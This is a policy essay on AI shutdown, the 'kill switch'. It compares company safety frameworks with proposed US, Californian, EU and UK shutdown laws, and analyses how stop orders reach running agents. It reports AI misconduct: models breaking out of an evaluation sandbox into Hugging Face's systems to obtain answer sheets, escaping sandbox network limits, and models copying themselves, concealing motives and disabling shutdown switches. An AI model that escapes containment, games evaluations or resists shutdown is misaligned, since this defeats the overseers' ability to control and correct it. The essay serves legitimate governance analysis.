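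Meta's threshold also depends on what other companies have released. In the wording METR quotes, Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a set of catastrophic scenarios. Once a competitor's model offers the same help, Meta's model is no longer unique in offering it, even if it is as dangerous as before. The Technology Innovation Institute is one of the six original signatories with no policy on METR's list. Its chief executive said at Seoul that it was committed to releasing its language models openly.

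### Pressure from published thresholds

Supporters of the Seoul commitments did not expect them to be enough on their own. Bengio thought they would "obviously" need regulation alongside them, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, expected them to help lay the foundation for national laws.

Hendrycks has turned out to be largely right. SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are asked to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. METR compares both texts with the company policies, and they are clearly similar. But SB 53 contains nothing about shutdown, which suggests that lawmakers who start from what companies already do are likely to copy the gaps too.

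Published thresholds can also put pressure on a company from inside. In its current policy, Anthropic counts this "forcing function" among the policy's past successes because a public commitment gave teams a reason to finish safety work that might otherwise have lost out to commercial priorities. Astra is probably the best evidence from outside Anthropic. Because OpenAI had published a definition of Critical capability, it had a specific finding to announce in August, and anyone could ask how it would respond. OpenAI estimated that the expanded monitoring it introduced in response used computing power equal to roughly 20 percent of the amount being monitored.

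The threshold does not fully explain the pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* traced it to two events, the first being the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July. OpenAI stopped some research work immediately after that breach, before it had any finding about Astra. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also reported that the company had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. These cases show that the company will pause training or delay a release before a launch, when few customers depend on the model.

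### Promises that their makers can rewrite

Some doubted voluntary promises from the start. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) noted that four developers had agreed at the previous summit to let the British government's AI safety institute test their models before release, but three had reportedly not yet done so. The magazine asked the government when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

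All twelve policies in METR's comparison include a procedure for changing the policy, but fewer include a condition for halting anything. Companies have used these procedures often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, and its changes are the easiest to follow because it publishes a log of them.

The log on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) includes an unusually frank review of the first year. The company had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, left some basic techniques out of some tests, and failed to show in one area that it had the safety margin its policy required. It judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, which is plausible for a delay of three days. In two of the three cases, it responded by bringing the policy closer to its own practice, extending the testing interval to six months and no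 longer requiring a fixed margin. It also began to track the gaps in its testing.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the April 2025 revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. But the company also removed persuasion from the framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

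Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar escape clause in a footnote, and the February 2026 version made the idea central. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and fix what had not. The main reason given in the policy is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

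Anthropic still promises to delay developing and deploying "highly capable" models in two situations. The term roughly means models that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have dramatically sped up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it would delay until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained, but only while it kept a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a case of this kind, it would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a competitor with such a model is careless, which is the situation that worries people most.

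This is difficult to reconcile with the Seoul sentence, which has no exception for what competitors do. It does comply with the Seoul rule on changes, since Anthropic published the new text and its reasons. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is right, but it would have that freedom without any policy.

Anthropic's argument about competition is persuasive for decisions about what to build. It is also somewhat persuasive where the danger is misuse, because a criminal who loses access to one model can turn to another that is equally capable. It is much weaker for a fleet that malfunctions. If thousands of instances of one model start to damage their users' systems, shutting them down prevents that damage whatever other companies are selling. Competition also does not explain why Anthropic had to drop the commitment to emergency exercises,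 because a company can practise a shutdown without losing any of its lead.

Other changes have made the policies stricter. Anthropic now promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of these reports, and the Trust must approve the reviewers. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to more kinds of research work. At Anthropic, at least, outsiders can now learn more about a dangerous model than they could in 2024, but the company has a weaker commitment to stop running it.

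SB 53 could change this for commitments that companies put in the frameworks the law requires. Shortly before it took effect, Anthropic praised it for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. But Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so it could rewrite that policy two months later without changing its legal obligations. In May, OpenAI (2026) similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework for regulators and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own practice. Both companies' legal documents cover the response to safety incidents. California could enforce a commitment to withdraw a failing model only if it were in those documents, and even then the company could later remove it.

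## Government powers to require and order a shutdown

In 2026, lawmakers in Washington and officials in California proposed laws that would require developers to keep a shutdown capability and let officials order them to use it. Companies could not rewrite such laws as they can their own promises to withdraw a model. Federal law did neither in June, when the Commerce Department fell back on export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. In an essay summarised by Small Wars Journal, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the episode showed that the government had enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

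### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is the most detailed proposal for a shutdown duty. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, although Democrats will then control the House and Lieu will be part of its leadership.

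The bill leaves much of the detail to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would have 90 days to issue binding rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down, so companies could have to comply for three months before the standards came out.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or hosted service, and took in at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

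The phrase "such technology" is ambiguous. If it means a single model, the developer of a model released in March 2027 would have no duty for it until January 2028, because the model would have earned nothing in 2026. By then, the company might well have replaced it. If the phrase means all of a company's covered systems together, the duty would apply to the new model from the day of its release. The second reading makes far more sense, and the Secretary could adopt it by rule, because the bill lets the department update both definitions every year.

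A cloud company that resells a model could itself come under the Act, because the test depends on who operates and offers a system, not who trained it. SB 1047 had left the status of resold copies unclear. A company that only publishes open weights would usually fall outside the Act, because it would seldom earn $500 million from a hosted service.

### What a company would have to be able to do

Stopping inference and ending users' access are the simplest of the four abilities the bill requires. A company would also have to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that it or the Secretary had identified as a risk, and a breach of the company's own terms of service could count as a risk.

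The bill does not define the fourth ability, to "shut down" the technology. Shutting down presumably means more than stopping inference, because the drafters listed it separately. It might include stopping training, which SB 1047 named expressly. It might also include shutting down a developer's own harness, because the bill's definition of an AI system includes software that operates autonomously by using AI.

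The bill also describes a graduated response. A company could slow a model down, limit its computing power or number of users, disable one capability, suspend the model, or shut it down. It could also move customers to a backup system or an earlier version, a fallback that none of the other American proposals lists among its measures. But the bill only requires the Secretary to "consider" mandating these measures, and to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The press release *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) goes further than the bill's text by saying that the Act would "establish" such a framework.

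### An order follows an incident

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
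- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second has a threshold of harm. A coding agent that hides a failed test from a monitor has arguably concealed an action, and one that rewrites its own safety settings to finish a job is arguably a case of lost control in the bill's sense. Each would be a covered incident even if nobody suffered a loss. The company would have to report it within 15 days, and the Secretary could issue an order proportionate to the incident.

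For the gravest dangers, however, this power comes late, because the Secretary can act only after a covered incident has occurred. If researchers showed that a popular model could guide an amateur through an attack on a city's water supply, but nobody had yet tried it, the Secretary would have no power to act. Some of the bill's supporters have described the power as broader than this. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed a power to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", and his colleague MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, wrote of orders "in the face of catastrophic risks". The phrase "credible risk" appears in the bill's passage on graduated response, which guides the rules for companies, not the Secretary's orders.

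An order would go to "the covered entity at issue", meaning the company whose system was involved. If a runaway agent's harness switched to another company's model, the Secretary could not order that company to act until a second incident occurred on its model. That incident might follow quickly, since the agent would presumably keep pursuing the same goal, but officials would have to repeat the process each time the harness switched suppliers.

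The bill also sets no deadline for the stop. "As soon as practicable" applies to three accompanying duties: preserving the weights and records, notifying operators and users where practicable, and confirming to the Secretary that the company has carried out the order. The duty to confirm implies that the stop should be just as prompt, and the Secretary could presumably write a time limit into the order. But the statute itself would treat a company that stopped in ten minutes the same as one that took two days and had a plausible engineering reason.

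### Petition, review and fines

A company that disagreed with an order would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the petition would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so the company would have to keep the model off for up to a week before the petition was decided. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order within 60 days after it was issued. The bill does not require the court to expedite its review, although nothing in it removes the court's ordinary power to put an order on hold. The order would have no expiry date, and the Secretary would not have to state what the company must do to get it lifted.

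Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the Act's general duties and $20 million a day for breaking its emergency provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The larger fine is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in more than $7.3 billion a year. The Secretary could also refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an injunction. The injunction is probably the greater threat to a company that refuses outright.

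A clause near the end weakens the Act considerably. A failure to comply does not count as a violation if it results from a "technical defect" that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the clause would let a developer whose shutdown failed because of a software fault spend four weeks on the repair while the model kept running, and pay no penalty. The drafters probably had minor faults in mind, but they applied the clause to the whole section, including emergency orders. Government inspectors would check whether a shutdown had worked only after one was ordered, so such a defect could easily go unnoticed until then.

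### Would the bill have applied to the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to that breach, but the bill may not cover it. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI had been running an internal evaluation that prompted its models to pursue advanced hacking.

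On one reading, the exclusion covers the models' conduct, because that conduct began in a structured test and was part of their attempt to complete it. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* described the government's power as applying to "a deployed model", and a model under internal evaluation is not deployed.

On the other reading, the exclusion applied only inside the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and another company's live servers were not part of one. "Other structured testing" has no definition, but a court would probably expect it to resemble red-teaming. This reading also fits the purpose of the exclusion, which is to let companies provoke bad behaviour safely without having to report each instance. It is the better reading, but it does not make it certain that the Act covers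 the breach.

The Act may not cover the model involved in the breach. Lieu's office identified it as GPT-5.6 Sol, but Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call, reported that the test used a model OpenAI had not released. The Act applies to companies that offer "such technology" to others and earn money from it. OpenAI clearly does so with its products, but whether that brings in an unreleased model depends on the meaning of "such technology", which also makes the revenue test uncertain.

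Another open question is whether OpenAI intended the models' goal. The models attacked Hugging Face to get the answer sheets for their evaluation, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the magazine Reason that this was a system "directed to do something, and then did it". If the goal was to score well at hacking, OpenAI had intended it, and only the means were unauthorised. But the bill lists subverting a monitor or altering safety restrictions as examples of lost control, so the government could argue that breaking out of a sandbox was similar enough to count.

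Lieu's office also cites the June case, in which it says the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models because their hacking capabilities were so advanced. This case falls more clearly outside the bill, because a dangerous capability is not one of the four kinds of incident. So the bill would have given the Secretary no power over one of the two events that its sponsors say it addresses, and disputed power over the other. Two amendments would largely fix this. One would limit the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment, and the other would allow an order when harm is imminent.

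### Kennedy's button and Sanders' ban

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company, rather than the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, Anews reported. Paul said an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy rejected the offer as another delay.

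The Senate therefore never voted on the idea itself, but the bill had poor prospects anyway. Kennedy told Fox News that he saw "no appetite in my caucus" for regulating AI (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). The day before, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators from both parties expected none of the pending AI bills to advance, even though the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for the industry to slow down. Kennedy conceded that his bill was imperfect but thought that Congress would otherwise do nothing, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

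A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and systems with dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands", according to the Office of Sen. Sanders. Lieu's bill would give the government grounds for an order when a model resists shutdown, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would make it illegal to build or deploy such a model. A ban avoids the problem of stopping a model that is already resisting, but it relies on testers to find the ability in time.

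### The FRONTIER Act's suspension power

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a House bill sponsored by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), supplies much of what Lieu's order power lacks. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", without waiting for harm. The risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. These include weapons assistance that is not publicly available, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

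An order could cover a company's internal use and development of a model as well as its public release. It would therefore have covered OpenAI's evaluation in July if the Secretary could show that the risk was large enough. An order could also be limited to certain users, purposes or channels of access. Every order would have to include a timeline for compliance and the criteria for lifting it.

The procedure has two stages. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning if the danger was too imminent to give any. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, and the government would bear the burden of proof. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding.

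Companies might object most to the limits on the courts. Judges could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The Secretary could therefore keep a model off for 45 days and let the order lapse without ever having to defend it in court on any other grounds. Lieu's bill would let a company go to court on the first day.

The bill covers copies more carefully than Lieu's does. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them, probably including a cloud company that resells the model. It would also apply to fine-tuned and compressed versions, and to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. However, someone who downloaded the weights and ran them independently would not be acting in concert with anyone, so the order could cover that person's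 copy without binding the person.

Violations could carry penalties of $10 million a day, and wilful violations could carry up to 10 years in prison. But the bill requires a developer's safety framework to cover responding to critical safety incidents, not the ability to shut a model down. Commerce might therefore issue a carefully limited order that the company had no means of carrying out, as happened in June. Lieu's bill has the opposite weakness, so the two bills would work better together.

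The FRONTIER Act would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block an export-control order issued on that ground. The department could still try to justify such an order on other grounds.

### California's report

While Congress stalled, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September telling two state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how the law could require a kill switch and which loss-of-control incidents companies should have to report (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts.

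Under the report's proposals, companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Developers would prepare the protocols with their cloud providers, and independent bodies would test them regularly, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The article also lists what the protocols would cover, which includes stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access.

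Under a California proposal, state officials could issue an emergency order if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and they would have to lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and update its guidance.

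The state is meant to act only after companies have had the chance to. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as meant for cases in which companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong, and Al Bayan adds cases in which they are unable to. Letting companies act first is sensible, but they need a deadline. A company that is still investigating has not refused, so without a deadline officials might wait through the hours when a shutdown would do the most good. According to Al Bayan, the report also acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

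None of this is law yet. California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to enact "real shutdown authority". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, was encouraged that the report advanced discussion of issues such as independent evaluation.

Federal law could still interfere with state shutdown powers. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California's emergency power would probably survive because a shutdown order falls outside those areas, but the bill might block outside checks on companies' shutdown protocols and the faster incident reports that officials would use to decide when to act. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that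 would preserve more protective state laws, but by 26 November Broadband Breakfast had found no matching bill text. Lieu has said he would reject a federal standard that stops states from setting stricter rules.

### Europe's stop button and Britain's bill

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already contains two relevant powers, though neither closely resembles the American proposals. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help run power grids, must design them so that the person overseeing a system can bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This controls only one system in one place, so a hospital could stop its own diagnostic tool but the copies in other hospitals would keep running. The safe-state requirement is still worth copying, because none of the American bills addresses what happens to work in progress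 when a system is stopped. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and from August 2027 to as late as August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Commission's other power comes closer to a fleet-wide shutdown. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, the power is better suited to a model that has failed an evaluation than to one causing harm that must be stopped within hours. A withdrawal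 from the European market would also leave the model running everywhere else.

In Britain, a proposed amendment would add an AI shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. The bill regulates the operators of essential services and some of their digital suppliers, including larger data centres. Even without the amendment, it would let ministers give these operators binding directions when a compromise of their systems threatens national security. A shutdown power that works through data centres could stop a model regardless of who developed it, but only in Britain, and it might also stop everything else running on the same machines.

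| Measure | Who decides | Trigger | Reach | Appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Secretary of Homeland Security; companies must keep the capability | A covered incident has occurred | The company involved | Petition within 48 hours, without suspending the order; appeals court within 60 days | In committee, 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own judgement | Advanced models sold in the US | None needed, as there is no government order | Blocked in the Senate, 16 September 2026 |
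| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | The developer, its affiliates and those acting with them; modified versions | Hearing on request; courts after a final order | Introduced; revision outlined 19 November 2026 |
| California report | The company first, then the state | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Developers of advanced models, with their cloud providers | Court challenge; the order stands unless a judge suspends it | Recommendation of 16 November 2026 |
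| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Ministers | Compromised systems that threaten national security | Regulated operators, including larger data centres | Judicial review | Introduced November 2025; AI shutdown power proposed by amendment |
| EU AI Act, stop function | The person overseeing the system | That person's judgement | One high-risk system | None needed | Enacted 2024; postponement proposed November 2025 |
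| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Breach of the rules or serious systemic risk | The EU market | EU courts | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

### Who should hold the switch

Thierer objects to Lieu's bill mainly because a government could abuse it. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that any mandatory kill switch over an information or communications technology is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and he also sees a conflict with the First Amendment. According to the article, a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because people worried about free speech and a single point of failure.

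The bill's text partly supports this worry. After any covered incident, however small, the Secretary could order a company to suspend accounts that the Secretary had identified as likely to break the company's terms of service. The order would have to be proportionate, but the government would not have to publish it, and the company's confidential submissions would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. For a department that disliked how an advocacy group was using a chatbot, this power would be more useful and far less conspicuous than a full shutdown.

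Lieu responds that the government needs "clear authority and process", and his office called the June use of export law awkward. His argument is good as far as it goes, because the government has already shut down two models without a statute written for the purpose and could still act if Congress refused to pass one. But his bill would add a new power without barring use of the existing one. Only the FRONTIER Act would bar it, and that act would also require final orders to be published, with redactions.

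Klaassen and Frazier complained that lawmakers had left it unclear when a shutdown would be justified. They are right about the loss-of-control trigger in Lieu's bill, which would cover both a catastrophe and a misbehaving coding assistant. Paul's objection about doctors is weaker against this bill than against Kennedy's, because the thresholds of $100 million and $500 million would exempt almost every maker of medical software. However, a prescription tool built on a covered model would still stop working when the model did. The Washington Examiner op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) treated the switch itself as the greater danger.

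Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, disagrees. He compares shutdown controls to a car's brakes and predicts that developers who have them will release products faster and win customers that others cannot. If he is right, the market should already be rewarding companies for practising shutdowns, yet Anthropic dropped its published commitment to emergency exercises in a year of intense competition. The danger of false reassurance is real, but it comes mainly from requiring a capability without requiring anyone to demonstrate it, and legislators could fix this by requiring demonstrations.

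Semafor doubted that a mandated switch would be easy to implement, because models have already been caught copying themselves, hiding their motives and disabling shutdown switches. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, also cited similar test results, but as a reason to pass the bill. The results support requiring a switch that the model cannot access, which Lieu's text does not mention.

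Thierer's point about foreign competition is harder to answer. He notes that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so a shutdown order would leave them running. Like Anthropic's argument about careless competitors, this point is stronger against orders meant to prevent misuse than against orders to stop a malfunctioning fleet.

Public support for a shutdown capability leaves open who should decide when to use it. USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* reported that Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters favoured a guaranteed shutdown capability, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has floated mandatory kill switches. Kennedy's bill would satisfy both, since the company would keep the switch. His approach has the advantage that a developer can see its own systems and act within minutes, but the developer also bears the cost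 of stopping and may hesitate. In the week of California's report, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins, companies will have a stronger reason to use a shutdown switch even when no official controls it.

California's order of responsibility, with the company acting first and the state stepping in if it fails, makes the best use of what each side knows, but it depends on the state finding out in time. Under Lieu's bill, a company could wait 15 days before reporting an incident, and a fleet causing harm could do most of its damage before the Secretary had grounds to act. The California report would shorten the state's own 15-day limit to 48 hours and keep the 24-hour limit for imminent catastrophic risks. Even 24 hours is a long time for software, so under any of these proposals the developer would decide whether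 to shut down during the first day, unless the harm was already public.

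## How a stop order reaches running agents and which copies it misses

Suppose a developer has decided to stop its fleet, or a government has ordered it to. The order still has to travel to servers, job queues, resellers and customers' machines, and each of them adds a delay. Total stop time runs from the moment something goes wrong to the moment the activity ends:

total stop time = detection + decision + delivery + wind-down

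It takes time for somebody to notice a fault (detection) and for somebody with authority to order a stop (decision). The order then takes time to reach the systems that can carry it out (delivery), and those systems need time to end the work in progress (wind-down).

### Delays before the order

OpenAI introduced Control Room in November to halt research jobs, and advertises a time of 35 seconds. That figure covers only delivery of the stop order. It is measured from when the instruction to stop arrives, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

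An incident in September shows how much time can pass before that. One of OpenAI's research models found a gap in the internet restrictions of its training sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that monitoring software caught this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. A better switch would have fixed the failed automatic stop, but staff also needed a clear rule about who decides to stop a run.

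By then OpenAI had its 30-minute rule for clearing alarms. If the rule and Control Room work as designed, the longest delay from alert to last output is 30 minutes and 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to cut the 35 seconds to zero, which would shorten the total by about 2 percent.

Detection can take far longer than either. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of a security company, gives examples from this year: a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. People would presumably notice a fleet-wide failure sooner, but it could also do its damage sooner. Participants at a May workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that agent failures may unfold faster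 than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Cutting off the model

Engineers send a stop order through the control plane, the systems that configure and command the servers running a service. They have to know which part of the control plane manages which servers, and even a developer can get this wrong. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change that the company released in July 2025 to a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work. The cluster also managed some of the servers that answered customers, so the change disrupted one model's service for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35. In a shutdown, an engineer who made the same mistake might leave the cluster out of the stop order, and its instances would keep running.

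Once the command is in the control plane, the servers have to refuse new requests. Control Room does this without relying on the program it is stopping. Every research job has to register for an identifier and send it with each request for model output. The inference engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, and refuses the request if somebody has stopped the job. The research program may keep running, but it receives no more output from the model.

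The 35-second delay comes from caching. Because traffic is so heavy, the system stores recent permissions for a short time instead of looking each one up again, so a job can keep running on a stored permission briefly after the stop order. In any large service that stores permissions, a shorter storage time stops jobs faster but puts more load on the central system.

Refusing a harness's requests doesn't stop it from sending more. Programmers often write software to retry failed requests, since most failures are brief overloads. If a shutdown returns the same error as an overload, thousands of harnesses will keep retrying until the block lifts. The developer can reduce this problem by returning a distinct error for a withdrawn model, although a harness that doesn't check error types will still retry.

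The developer must also decide whether to let replies in progress finish or cut them off. Cutting them off is quicker, since letting them finish extends the wind-down by the time the longest reply takes. Neither choice affects an action that the harness has already started in response to an earlier reply.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested what happens to such actions in six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Khan built tiny workflows without any AI model, in which an "action" only wrote a line to a log, to see whether the line appeared before or after the stop. In all six frameworks, an action could still go through after the framework had reported the run cancelled.

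In the Python frameworks, this happened when the action ran on a separate thread, which the framework could not interrupt. In three of them, Khan also tried a version that the framework could interrupt, and that version stopped cleanly. An operator pressing "cancel" would not know which kind of action was running.

Pausing had a similar gap. In all five of the frameworks that can hold an action until a person approves it, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause. Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions that shared a step with the pause went ahead, and none of the 694 that came later or depended on the approval did.

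Each of these leftovers is small because, according to Khan, a failed cancellation affects only one action in progress. But in a fleet of a million agents, if 1% were in the middle of an uninterruptible action, 10,000 actions would take effect after the stop.

Khan's solution is to route every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate blocked all the violations he had measured and added about a millisecond to each write. But it can't stop an action that bypasses it. Whoever runs the harness also has to install the gate, so a developer can't add one to agents that its customers have built.

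### Keys, queues and agents that start agents

The developer can cancel the key an agent uses to access the model, but the keys for tools such as email, code repositories and payment systems belong to the customer or to outside services, which have to cancel them separately.

Cancelling a key may not take effect immediately. Some services accept an access token until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid, so an agent with an hour-long token could keep its access for most of an hour. Shorter token lifetimes limit the delay. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) favours giving each agent a stable identity record but only short-lived, narrow permissions. The record would state whether the agent may create other agents.

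An agent can pass its access on to sub-agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the observation that stopping an agent may require separate action on each of its sub-agents. The paper proposes a contractual "kill switch" in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, directly or indirectly. This would save a lot of searching, but only if every service that accepts a derived credential also checks where it came from.

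Revocation can also be incomplete. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's session from removing its identity. An agent whose session has ended may still have its registration and its trusted links to other systems, which somebody could use again. Keeping these is convenient after a temporary pause but dangerous after a compromise.

Queued work may go ahead even after every key is cancelled. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes its token and sees its process exit. All three really happen, but the queue has already accepted the message, so a worker on another machine can pick it up and complete the reservation.

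The acknowledgement showed only that some endpoint had accepted the cancellation request. The process exit showed that one process had ended, and the revocation showed that the issuer no longer accepted one particular token. The operator could shut down the remote worker too, but that might interrupt legitimate work it was doing for someone else.

Zhu and Wang propose withdrawing permission at its source and then placing a barrier, which they call a fence, at every service that could still carry out an action. In a small simulated test, an action scheduled before the stop still went through in the two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that withdrew permission without a fence. It did not go through in the two runs that combined withdrawal with a fence. For an agent that books travel, the airline's or hotel's system, or a gateway in front of it, therefore has to take part in the stop.

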